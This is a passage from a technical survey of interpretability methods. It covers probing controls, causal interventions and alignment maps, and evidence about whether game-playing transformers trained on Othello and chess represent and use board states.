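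Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using parts of speech as labels. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code correctly favored the real labels, which took 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs for this layer, accuracy wrongly favored the random labels eight times, while description length never did.

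Description length still depends on the kind of probe and the training procedure, which the sender and receiver have to agree on. If the probe learns a regularity slowly, the description will be long even if another probe would find that regularity at once.

### Random labels, untrained networks and the raw input

A probe's score is more informative when compared with its score on a task where there is nothing to find. Voita and Titov took their random labels from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives each word a fixed random label, so a probe can do well on it only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On another layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with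 one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang prefer the linear probe because the other gained only a tenth of a point on the real task, with a much greater capacity to memorise.

For Othello, a researcher could give each of the 60 move tokens a random colour and train the probe to report the colour of the latest move. The control should also preserve any shortcuts available with the real labels. For example, boards fill up as a game goes on, so a probe can guess whether a square is empty from the number of moves alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Position offers a similar shortcut here, because states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states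 at the same position in the chain. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average in the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The equivalent control for Othello would shuffle board labels among positions with the same number of moves.

Hewitt and Liang ask whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes the property or whether the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues reply that the two are the same in terms of mutual information, and that one should always use the most accurate probe because it gives the tightest estimate. They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language requires a lot of it. The objection is fair if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but when the moves determine the board, that quantity is known before anyone trains a probe.

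Pimentel and colleagues' own results make mutual information hard to defend as the measure. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, on parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they can't contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's do. Yet the estimates for BERT were lower in six of the languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. The estimates evidently reflected how easily the probes could learn to extract the information from a limited set of examples. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work properly define this ease of extraction.

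Control tasks depend on the assumption that the representation does not already contain the random labels, so any success comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on this assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.5% accuracy on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

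A researcher can also randomise the representation and leave the labels alone. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are random. A common way to randomise the representation is to use an untrained network. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, and a probe identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The online code lengths differed more, at 294 kilobits for the random network and 192 for the trained one. An untrained network mixes its inputs without losing them, so the probe's score on it shows how much that probe can extract from a random mixture.

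The remaining control is a probe on the raw input. If it reads the board as well as a probe on the activations does, the network's processing hasn't made the board any easier to read. Subtracting one score from the other can mislead, however. Suppose S is the colour of two discs, worth 1 bit each, and a linear probe can read only the first from the raw input B and only the second from T. Each probe scores 1 bit and the difference is zero, although T has made something new readable. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving one probe B alone and another probe both B and T:

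I_V(T→S|B) = H_V(S|B) − H_V(S|B,T).

In the example, this comes to 1 bit. The raw moves are one possible baseline, and a stricter one could apply a different set of rules to the same moves.

### Why no decoder is neutral

All of these measures need a family of decoders, and choosing one involves guessing how the network stores information. Using a linear probe means assuming that each value of the variable corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that if a network stores the same value along a curve or as a combination of two others, the total information can be high and the usable information low. Suppose an Othello network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. To get the disc's colour, a decoder has to combine this record with whose turn it is, just as it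 had to combine the two flips, so a linear probe for black and white may fail even though the network stores the complete board.

A probe with hidden layers has the opposite fault, because it can do part of the computation that a researcher wants to attribute to the network. Controls show how much a probe can do by itself, but they don't determine how much it should be allowed to do. Finzi and colleagues treat this dependence on the observer as an essential property of information. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks random to any observer who has limited computing time and lacks the seed.

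The best-justified family of decoders is the set of computations that the network's own later layers can perform. Information that those layers can't extract doesn't affect the output, even if another decoder can read it easily. But the layers may not use everything they can extract. In an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, a probe read tense from networks whose task did not require it. To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes.

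### Changing what the probe reads

A linear probe for e5 computes a score w·T + b, where w is a list of weights. Say that a positive score means black and a negative one white. The smallest change to T that reverses the score is a step along w:

T′ = T − 2(w·T + b) w / ‖w‖².

Substituting T′ into the formula for the score gives −(w·T + b), so the probe now outputs white with the same confidence. The researcher replaces T with T′ and lets the later layers run. After f5 f6 e6, the four moves that a white e5 would make legal should become likely.

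If the predictions stay the same, the network may not use this information, it may rely on a second copy elsewhere, or later layers may read e5 along a different direction from the one the probe learned. A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a failed one, especially when the output changes exactly as the rules require on many boards.

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general test. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, for instance one that computes the 64 squares from the moves and the legal moves from the squares, then changes the same variable in the algorithm and in the network and compares the results. For example, e5 ends black in the base game f5 f6 e6 and white in the source game d3 c5 d6, with White to move in both. The researcher copies the value of e5 from the source game into the base game in the algorithm, which gives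 a board where White has six legal moves. They make the same swap in the network by copying whatever part of the activations is thought to carry e5. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

Researchers pick out the relevant part of the activations with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites T in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to e5, copy their values from the source game, and apply φ in reverse to get back to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. φ is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

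### What unrestricted alignment maps can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if φ is unrestricted, because under five assumptions any algorithm for the task passes it perfectly on any network. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Every layer must give different activations to different inputs. For every output, each layer must have some activations that produce it. It must be possible to match the order of the algorithm's steps to the order of the network's layers. Finally, the network must solve the task.

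Roughly, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activations, φ can identify the input exactly. When a swap produces a new combination of coordinates, the inverse of φ can send that combination to any activations that yield the required answer. The map then performs the computation that we would attribute to the network based on the test. The second assumption also made mutual information useless for the board, so an unrestricted alignment map fails for much the same reason as an unrestricted decoder.

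The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads a short text that introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and breaks off as Kristi hands something over. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters before and after training. With a flexible non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, it was close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's own performance.

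A high score in a causal test therefore means little unless the researcher reports which maps were allowed and how well the same maps score on an untrained network. Testing on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed to generalise, as a lookup table would. They are inclined to see the results for linear maps as support for the idea that networks store variables along directions, but admit they can't justify this formally.

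The problem remains even if φ is restricted to linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. In its example, an English model encodes the gender of a sentence's subject in one direction, which has no effect on the verb. The model makes the verb plural when the activations are high enough along a different direction.

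An invented example shows how swapping activations along one direction can mislead. The activations are pairs (gender, number), and the model produces a plural verb whenever the second value is above zero. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so both get singular verbs. The direction φ is the diagonal, along which both values increase equally. The two sentences differ by 4/√2 along φ, so copying the woman's value along φ into the man's sentence adds 2 to both numbers. The result is (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The swap wrongly suggests that the model derives the verb's number from the subject's gender.

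The same paper finds a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a two-dimensional subspace that appeared to hold the carried 1. Swapping a value there changed the tens digit as the written method of addition predicts. But deleting the whole subspace reduced accuracy only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the subspace to add, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion. In ordinary subject–verb agreement, where the model does use the number of the subject, the direction that separated the inputs also steered the output. A researcher who claims to have found e5 in an Othello network should therefore check that black and white positions already lie where the intervention would put them, and that deleting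 the subspace makes the predictions worse.

### A bottleneck based on interventions

The information bottleneck has the same weakness as probing, because I(T;Y) rewards any statistical connection between T and Y. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace that term with a causal one. Their method minimises

I(X;T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)),

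where do(T) means that someone sets T instead of observing it, and I_c is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that results. To set a summary T to a value t, one draws an input x from those that T assigns to t and sets X to x.

They illustrate the difference with mice. Laboratory strains are heavier than wild ones, and some mutations are more common in wild strains. In an extreme version, half the mice are heavy laboratory mice, half are light wild mice, and a harmless mutation occurs only in the wild ones. The mutation then perfectly predicts whether a mouse is heavy or light, with 1 bit of mutual information, but introducing it into a mouse doesn't change the mouse's weight, so I_c is zero. Simoes and colleagues simulated two systems in which a third variable, like the strain here, influenced both the input and Y. The causal method had data on that variable and could correct for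 it. When set to preserve as much causal control as possible, it found the correct summary in 98% of runs on one system and 95% on the other, while the ordinary bottleneck failed on both.

The method also works for a network if X is the activations at one layer and Y is the output. If a layer holds two copies of e5's colour and later layers use only one, both copies have the same mutual information with the output, but setting the unused copy has no effect, so its causal information is zero. Researchers can set a network's activations and run it, whereas with mice they must estimate the effects of interventions from observations and correct for the strain. They still have to decide which activations to set and how often, since I_c depends on that choice. Artificial combinations may also produce behaviour that never occurs in a real game.

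The causal bottleneck measures what information the network uses, but it doesn't identify the board. When Y is the next move, it groups activations by their effect on that move, so two boards with the same legal moves can end up in the same group, as they do in the next-token partition. To test whether a network distinguishes those boards, a researcher still has to name the squares and predict from the rules how changing each one should affect the next move and later ones.

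## What did board-state targets reveal in game-playing transformers?

Researchers first tested whether transformers track a board by looking only at their predictions. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) writes each chess move as a starting square and an ending square, so e2e4 moves the piece on e2 to e4. Its test gives the network a list of moves followed by a starting square, then checks where the network predicts the piece on that square will go. If the piece is a bishop, the predicted squares should lie on its diagonals. The networks appeared to track the pieces, but the test can't show how the networks represent the board internally. Li and colleagues studied that question in 2022 with Othello-GPT.

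### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones, and another on about 112,000 championship games between people. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another version on 20 million synthetic games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. This version still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

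They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. On average over a full game, 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so a probe that always outputs "empty" is wrong on about 53% of squares. A probe that identified every filled square but chose each disc's colour at random would be wrong on half of those, or 26.5% of all squares. The table gives the trained probes' error rates at the best layer. The non-linear probe has one hidden layer.

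| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The errors on the untrained network are close to 26.5%, as expected if its activations contain information about which squares are filled, which follows directly from the list of moves, but almost nothing usable about colour. The non-linear probe does hardly any better there than the linear one, so it can't be computing the flips itself. Its success on the trained network must therefore come largely from something the network has computed. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way". Their claim that the network represents the board has held up better than their claim that the form is nonlinear.

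### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is the edited board and α is the step size. They did this at the latest position in the sequence, after the fourth layer and again after every later one. The repetition was necessary because attention brings in information from earlier positions, which the edit hasn't touched. In one case they show, the layer after the first edit restored the disc to its original colour.

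The test compares the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most likely predictions. After f5 f6 e6, turning e5 white gives White six legal moves. If five of the network's top six predictions are legal, there are two errors, one illegal move predicted and one legal move left out. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such cases on boards that can arise in play. Without the edit, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12. Since errors come in pairs, at most 6 boards in 100 had any.

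Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, and the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is a demanding control because the network can't have memorised what follows these boards. A network that had only learned to recognise whole positions couldn't be expected to predict the right moves. The result suggests that the network combines the contents of separate squares, as the rules require.

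Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which squares a prediction depends on. They picked a predicted move, changed each disc in turn, and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because expert players choose moves for reasons beyond legality. However, the method can miss relevant squares when a move flips discs along two lines, because changing a disc in one line leaves the move legal.

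### Mine, yours or empty

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) examined the same network with different labels. It labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black, white or empty. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% at its best layer with the old ones. A non-linear probe had reached 98.7% with the old labels. The linear probe did worse on black and white because identifying a piece's colour required combining whether it was mine or yours with whose turn it was, which a linear probe can't do.

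Nanda and colleagues' baselines were not very strict. Their probe on an untrained network scored about 35%, although always answering "empty" would score about 47%. Choosing the most common content of each square at each point in the game scored 61.8%. A harder test would give the probe credit only for what it can't get from a simple record of who placed each disc. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale of this kind:

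(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well simple information already predicts the target, and the ceiling is how well the full input allows it to be predicted. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello boards, using floors computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but others could largely be explained by the text.

The linear code also made editing much simpler. Li and colleagues had needed many small steps through a non-linear probe. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed discs from the board and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats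 such edits in networks trained on several games with different rules.

A linear code can also help show how the network builds the board, because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from each component. Each attention operation consists of several heads, which look up earlier positions in parallel. A probe could tell empty squares from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's heads and 98.9% after them. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's, which fits player-relative coding well. The network also has directions for the discs that the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted one of these directions, errors measured against the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

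*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that this doesn't fit the later part of the game. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer whose activations gave the correct legal moves when passed straight to the output step. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the board filled up. The result was similar when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

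Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so the network could predict moves fairly well just from which squares are empty. Editing its representation of the board still worked in these positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to predict a move, or makes a rough prediction early and refines it with the board representation. In either case, a successful edit shows that this representation can determine the prediction, but not that the original prediction came from it alone.

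### Smaller networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. In the eight-layer network, the accuracy of player-relative probes rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the last. First-layer accuracy was similar in the networks with one, four and eight layers, so probes can recover the board fairly well even from a one-layer network. It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from tracking changes to the board, since a disc that nobody has flipped still belongs to the player who placed it.

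Their interventions differed from the earlier ones. They chose two possible moves from the same position, each leading to a different board. They ran the network on the second move, replaced the board in its activations at a single layer with the board from the first move, and compared the resulting predictions with those the network makes when given the first move. In the eight-layer network, the replacement worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although probes read the board there almost perfectly.

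The one-layer networks didn't respond to the interventions either. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the board can be read from these networks' activations but that the networks don't use it to choose moves. This is probably because the probed activations come after the only layer and go straight to the output. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, such as an opponent's disc with one's own disc behind it, and no layer is left to compute them. The same explanation could apply to the last two layers of the larger network, where Li and colleagues also suspected that too little computation remained to adapt to an edited board. However, a network with four layers and one head responded much like the one with eight layers and eight heads.

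A network may not use the board state at a layer where a probe can read it, even if it uses the board state at other layers. An experimenter who edited only the last layer of Othello-GPT would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the board.

### Chess and the strength of the players

The successful edits in Othello were made to networks trained on random games. The same methods had worked poorly on the network trained on human games, and Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that it had been trained on too few games. Chess offered more data, and Karvonen trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games, about 120 times as many as in the Othello championship set. The networks read each game one character at a time and predicted the next character. Their moves were legal at least 99.6% of the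 time, and the larger network had a win rate of 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

A chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Karvonen's linear probes, which used player-relative labels, classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller. On untrained networks they reached about 75%.

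For each edit, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. Moves were then judged on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal.

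The edit may have improved the results partly by discouraging the network from moving that piece, since most other moves would be legal with or without it. But the edited network's moves were legal on the original board only 85.4% of the time, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only once the piece had gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. These moves are hard to explain unless the network treated the square as empty. The edits also made the positions of other pieces less distinct. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength in each case separately, the success rate rose to about 98%. Other chess networks have given weaker results. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found that in most of their 24 networks, the board read from the last layer had little causal connection with the predicted moves.

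Human games, unlike random ones, also depend on the players' skill. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one. The network never received ratings, but an estimate of skill helps predict the next move because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position.

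A player's skill is a hidden fact about the world, but it isn't part of the board. The moves determine the board completely but give only evidence about skill, so even a perfect reader of the moves would sometimes misjudge a player. If the relevance variable is the board alone, the skill estimate counts as noise, like a planned rhyme in a language model, even if it helps with prediction.

To test whether the network uses its estimate of player skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Subtracting the resulting vector from the larger network's activations reduced its win rate against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding the vector only raised the win rate to 72.3% in ordinary games, but raised it from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. After random moves, the network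 seems to predict the kind of move a weak player would make, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The vector may also contain other differences between strong and weak games, such as the positions that tend to arise in them.

### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence of internal boards without using probes. They trained seven models on Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary language mostly didn't help and often slowed learning.

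Yuan and Søgaard then compared the networks in pairs. They took two networks' last-layer activations for the same games and looked for a linear map that would turn one network's vectors into the other's. The supervised version fits the map using pairs of vectors from the same moment in the same game. Without these pairings, the unsupervised version trains a second network to tell mapped vectors from real ones while adjusting the map to make this as hard as possible, then applies a refinement step. They measured the match by the average cosine similarity between the aligned vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They describe this as unsupervised grounding and report up to 99% accuracy, though the highest similarity in their table of pairs is 97.2%.

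This number measures how similar two networks' activations are. The comparison doesn't use the contents of the squares, so it can't show that either network represents them correctly. If two networks tracked only how many moves had been played, a linear map could align them perfectly even though neither represented the colour of any disc. Networks that both tracked the latest move, or which squares were filled, would also look similar. The comparison also uses the last layer, whose activations directly determine the output, so two networks trained to predict the same moves could be similar there just because their predictions are.

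Yuan and Søgaard aligned versions of the networks trained on only 20,000 games, not the ones that played almost perfectly. BART and Mistral, the pair with 97.2% similarity, predicted illegal moves 31.7% and 34.4% of the time after training on that many synthetic games. Two networks can evidently have very similar activations even when both often predict illegal moves.

Yuan and Søgaard also show examples in which the square whose vector is closest to the predicted move's vector is next to that move on the board. This is more direct evidence that the networks learn something about the layout, but it shows little about whose disc is on each square. Their results show that a wider range of network designs can learn to play legal moves. They don't support the claim of "considerably stronger evidence" for an internal board, because the earlier studies compared activations with the true board and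 then edited those activations, and this study does neither.

### Shared structure across squares

An ordinary linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents. Nothing in it connects "mine on e5" with "mine on e6" or with "yours on e5". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content. A linear map M turns the activations into a matrix B, and the score for content c on square s is

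score(s,c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

The vector rₛ extracts the information about square s from B, and the dot product of the result with f_c gives a score for content c, which is one of three possibilities. In the main version, rₛ has 52 numbers and f_c has two. In an invented example, f_c is (−2, 0) for empty, (1, 1) for mine and (1, −1) for yours. If rₛᵀB is (1, 1), the scores are −2, 2 and 0, and the probe classifies the square as "mine". If rₛᵀB is (−1, 0), the scores are 2, −1 and −1, and the probe classifies it as "empty". The vectors that the actual probe learned are arranged similarly, with one axis separating empty from filled squares and another separating the two players.

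This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to the same size with a standard method, which doesn't separate squares from contents, accuracy fell to 85%, so the ease of compressing its 192 directions can't alone explain the new probe's advantage. Combining the new probe's parts also nearly recovered the original linear directions. The same description of "mine" and "yours" therefore works across the whole board.

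The vectors for the squares also reflect the board's layout. For each square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belonged to squares next to it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Some of this could come from the game itself, since neighbouring squares in real games tend to have related contents. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, in which a random vector stood for each combination of square and content. With boards from real games, the distance between squares explained 24% of the variation. In a separate control, where they trained the probe on boards with randomly chosen contents, it explained 3%. So the layout comes partly from the statistics of the game, but the network's activations also contribute a good deal.

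Edits based on the new probe produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The linear edits did equally well, so these tests can't show which description is closer to the network's own computation. The experimenters tried a range of strengths for every test case, so the near-zero errors estimate what well-tuned edits can achieve. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and contents as separate parts, and they note that an analyst has to know in advance which structure to look for.

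Probes can read whether a move is legal as well as the state of the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) ran Othello-GPT on games that contained an illegal move and trained linear probes to detect it. The probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell which rule a move had broken: placing a disc on a filled square, failing to trap any of the opponent's discs, or playing out of turn.

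Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no labels. It measures the distance between the network's activations at consecutive moves and looks for a change in these distances around a suspected illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using features from one kind of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. These results show that information about legality is present after a move, but not whether the network uses it to choose the next move.

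### From readable to used

The evidence that these networks contain a readable board is very strong. Linear probes classify more than 99% of squares correctly in both Othello and chess, far more than they do on untrained networks. The evidence that the networks use the board is good but narrower. When researchers edit the board representation, the network's predictions change to match, and these edits work best in the middle layers. Deleting the board directions would show whether the network also predicts less well without them.

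| Experiment | Evidence of use | Claim left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Edits of single squares, on reachable and unreachable boards | The network predicts worse without this code |
| Nanda and colleagues | Adding directions for mine, yours and empty | Predictions late in the game depend on the board |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Replacing one board with another at a single layer | Smaller networks also follow edits to unreachable boards |
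| Karvonen | Deleting pieces, adding or subtracting a skill vector | The skill vector contains nothing but skill |
| Yuan and Søgaard | None | The shared features describe the board |
| Lee and colleagues | Edits of one or several squares | The network computes with squares and contents as separate parts |
| Cao and colleagues | None | The directions for legality affect later predictions |

The choice of edits also limits what these experiments can show. Li and colleagues changed a square only where this would alter the set of legal next moves, and Lee and colleagues checked explicitly that their edits did so. Otherwise there would have been no difference in the next prediction to measure. The tests therefore left out discs whose colour has no bearing on the next move, which are the discs that count as noise under a next-token target. The probes can read most of these discs too, since they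 are right about more than 99% of all squares. To find out whether the network uses them, researchers would have to edit them and follow the predictions over several later moves.

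## Do networks keep the whole state, or only what their outputs need?

The editing experiments on Othello-GPT changed only squares that affect the legal next moves. They show that parts of the board matter to the network's predictions, but not that the network uses the board as a whole. A probe could read all 64 squares even if the network responded differently to the same board reached by a different order of moves, or used only the facts that determine which moves are legal. Since 2024, researchers have tested these possibilities in several ways, some of which don't need a probe.

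### What a network learns from 100 examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test how a trained network learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. Suppose we train a network on some Othello games labelled 0 or 1, then give it a new list of moves that leads to one of the same boards by another route. A network that works with boards will give the new list the same label as the earlier game, while one that works with lists of moves may not.

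The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and draw 100 sequences with the labels of their states. They fine-tune the network on this small dataset, which means training it a little further, and record the labels it predicts for new sequences. They repeat this with 100 such datasets. Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to, and m_D(x) for the label the network predicts after training on dataset D. The two scores are

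R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

taken over pairs of sequences and over datasets. R-IB is high if the network gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same state. D-IB is high if it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different states. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB. Even a perfect learner gives two different states the same label half the time, since the labels are coin flips, so the researchers rescale both scores to run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

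For the walker on five positions, a network that uses only the next-token partition would always give positions 2, 3 and 4 the same label, so its R-IB would be 1. Its D-IB would be 40/67, or about 0.60, because it would not distinguish between inner positions, and pairs of these make up 27 of every 67 pairs of different positions in the long run.

The table gives the scores for three of the five network designs in the paper. LSTM and Mamba networks carry a running summary from token to token.

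| Network | Walker: R-IB | Walker: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The trained transformer's main weakness on the walker is its R-IB of 0.48. It often gives different labels to two sequences that end at the same position, so it splits states as well as merging them. A network using only the next-token partition would never split a state.

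On Othello, the transformer trained on games does no better than the untrained one, and its D-IB is clearly worse. The untrained scores are surprisingly high, and a shortcut may explain them. Each move fills one square permanently, so two games can reach the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order. A network that represented only which squares are filled would have a perfect R-IB and still distinguish many boards. The researchers tried to block this shortcut by using openings that reorder the same ten moves, but their inputs also include the shorter beginnings of these openings, which can contain different moves.

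A low R-IB also doesn't show that the board is missing from the activations. A transformer's activations determine the list of moves as well as the board, and 100 labels may be too few to show that only the board matters. The test shows which information a network relies on when it has to guess, and these networks don't rely mainly on the board. This matters in practice because networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also did better on new tasks that depend on the board, such as reporting which player has more discs.

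### Wrong boards with the right moves

The fall in the transformer's D-IB means that training on games made it more likely to treat different boards alike. To find out which boards, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves and pairs that didn't. In every network, the score was lower when the legal moves were the same, and the walker gave the same result. The networks therefore lean towards the next-token partition but don't follow it exactly.

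Another experiment revealed the lost distinctions by fine-tuning networks to output the whole board after they had learned to predict moves from one million games. The Mamba networks often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board they produced frequently matched those on the true board. The paper describes such a network as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

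Both results could arise even if the network isn't selectively keeping what its outputs need, and this is hard to rule out. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more squares in common than other pairs, so a network might confuse them simply because they look alike. A board with two or three wrong squares will also often have the right legal moves by chance. A stronger test would change the same number of squares at random and count how often the legal moves stay the same. The amount of training also matters, since the original Othello-GPT was trained on 20 times as many games, and linear probes read more than 99% of its squares correctly.

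### Orbits without forces

The clearest result in the paper comes from astronomy. Kepler accurately described the paths of the planets in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with forces and masses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the forces and masses that explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, given only as lists of positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new positions.

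Here the world state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

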